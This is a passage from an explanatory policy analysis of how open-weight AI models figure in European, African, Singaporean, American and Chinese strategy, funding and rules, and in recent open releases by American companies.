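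The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (October 2025) is mainly about adoption. The Commission planned to mobilise about €1 billion to spread AI through industries such as health care, energy and manufacturing. It also encouraged public bodies to buy European technology, especially open-source AI. Europeans worry about depending on America as well as China, so an American victory in the export race would not address that worry. The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) similarly puts African development needs first, including local languages, skills and infrastructure.

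Open models let these countries avoid choosing a side. Singapore's national AI programme has built versions of Sea-Lion, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The government gains a model that handles Indonesian or Thai better whichever base it uses, so it has no reason to count a version built on Qwen as a loss, though Washington might.

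This independence is limited because these countries still need chips, and the best ones are American designs. They benefit from having several competing suppliers, so dominance by either great power would be bad for them.

### Budgets, rules and releases

In the United States, open models have so far changed the official vocabulary more than the law. Support for them predates the Action Plan. In July 2024, an agency of Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights and recommended monitoring their risks instead. The Trump administration kept that approach but added the geopolitical argument that foreigners should build on American models.

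Federal spending on open models is small. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation awarded the research institute Ai2 $75 million over five years to develop fully open models for science, and Nvidia contributed another $77 million. The federal share is about 0.02 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested in 2025 alone. The grant helps researchers, but it is far smaller than the national effort the House chairmen want.

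American rules have sometimes worked against the stated aim of exporting AI. The brief ban in June 2026 on foreign access to Anthropic's frontier models gave foreign customers a reason to join another ecosystem, which matters if the largest ecosystem decides the race. The government apparently thought the security risk mattered more, which suggests that controlling the best models still takes priority over exporting AI when the two goals conflict.

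China has made larger changes, but open models explain only some of them. Its previous five-year plan, adopted in 2021, already supported open-source software communities. When the State Council praised open-source AI in August 2025, it was endorsing something DeepSeek and Alibaba had already done successfully. A state AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), set up in January 2025, can finance companies whether or not they publish their weights. AI Plus has more practical consequences because ministries and local governments have to carry it out.

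The clearest change is in what American companies release. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, its first open language models since 2019, and Nvidia and Meta have released new ones. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, 11 days after the House report and far too soon to be a response. These companies had commercial reasons to compete with Qwen and Kimi, regardless of how Washington defined progress.
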